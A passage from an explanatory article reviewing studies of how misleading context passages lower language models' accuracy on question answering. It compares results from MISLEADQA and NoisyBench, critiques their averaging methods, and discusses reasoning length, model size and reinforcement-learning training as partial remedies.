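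Earlier tests only partly support this. AddDoc's fake documents, which were false but out of scope, did no more harm to Llama 2 and Mixtral than the ordinary distractors they replaced. But Bhuiya and colleagues' complete chains were also compatible with the correct answer, and they lowered every model's score. An out-of-scope distractor can evidently still do a lot of harm if it is hard to tell apart from the evidence for the right answer.

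### Models that reason before they answer

The models in MISLEADQA had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. A model that wrote out the dates first might notice that 2002 and 2012 are different years. Wang and colleagues leave testing such models, and larger commercial ones, for future work. The closest evidence comes from *Lost in the Noise*, in which Lee and colleagues tested seven reasoning models on eleven datasets with and without misleading text. Their test, NoisyBench, covers mathematics problems and customer-service tasks as well as question answering.

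The misleading text had to look relevant, leave the correct answer unchanged and not give that answer away, but it was not chosen for being true or false. For one puzzle about a bartender and a psychologist, a language model wrote a story about store guards and a missing listening device. Because the story is invented, it is neither true nor false about the real world. One of the prompts used to check the texts requires something "factually false", but its criteria define this as not answering the question.

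For the three datasets about answering from documents, including MuSiQue, the misleading passages came with the data instead of being newly written by a model. One example asks who has won the Grammy for Album of the Year most often. The text includes a comment that Taylor Swift has the most wins, with four, and a passage saying that the sound engineer Serban Ghenea has five. The comment is true only if the count is limited to performers. Whether a statement in ordinary text is true can depend on the scope a reader gives it, and MISLEADQA avoids this problem only by stating the scope each time.

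Reasoning did not fully protect the models from the misleading passages. The table shows their scores on the two multi-hop question datasets, with no added text and with those passages.

| Model | MultihopRAG: clean | MultihopRAG: misleading | MuSiQue: clean | MuSiQue: misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 33.0 | 87.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.0 | 31.0 | 82.0 | 45.5 |
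| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 | 72.4 | 85.0 | 64.3 |

MuSiQue's passages come from Wikipedia, so most are presumably true, yet they still caused large losses. The size of the effect is uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 50 points on MuSiQue here, but only 5 to 8 when Yun and colleagues added wrong chains to rewritten MuSiQue questions. Something other than the misleading content, such as the length or arrangement of the text, may explain part of the larger drop.

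Lee and colleagues report an average drop of up to 80%, which overstates the typical damage because they use the harmonic mean, which a single score near zero pulls down sharply. The 80% drop is for a small model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, whose score on one customer-service task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average over the eleven datasets, its drop is about 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is 29% instead of 38%.

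More reasoning did not help the models recover. Lee and colleagues had them answer each question five times and sorted the answers by length. With misleading text, the longer answers were less accurate on every dataset they compared. Without it, longer answers on MuSiQue were more accurate. Question difficulty can't explain the pattern, because the comparison is between answers to the same question. But long reasoning may result from confusion rather than cause it, since a model that treats a distractor as relevant has more to work through.

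Increasing model size also offered limited protection. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger ones generally lost less accuracy, but the 14- and 32-billion versions did about equally well. In MISLEADQA, Qwen3-32B followed both kinds of misleading statement more often than Qwen3-8B did.

Training on misleading text brought some improvement. Lee and colleagues trained three models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them both for correct answers and for picking out the useful part of the context. With misleading text, this combination gave all three models their best average scores. On MuSiQue, though, the extra reward for picking out context did little to help. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 17.5 to 22.4 with the answer reward alone and to 20.5 with both rewards. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 8.1 to 34.3 with the answer reward alone and to 30.3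 with both.
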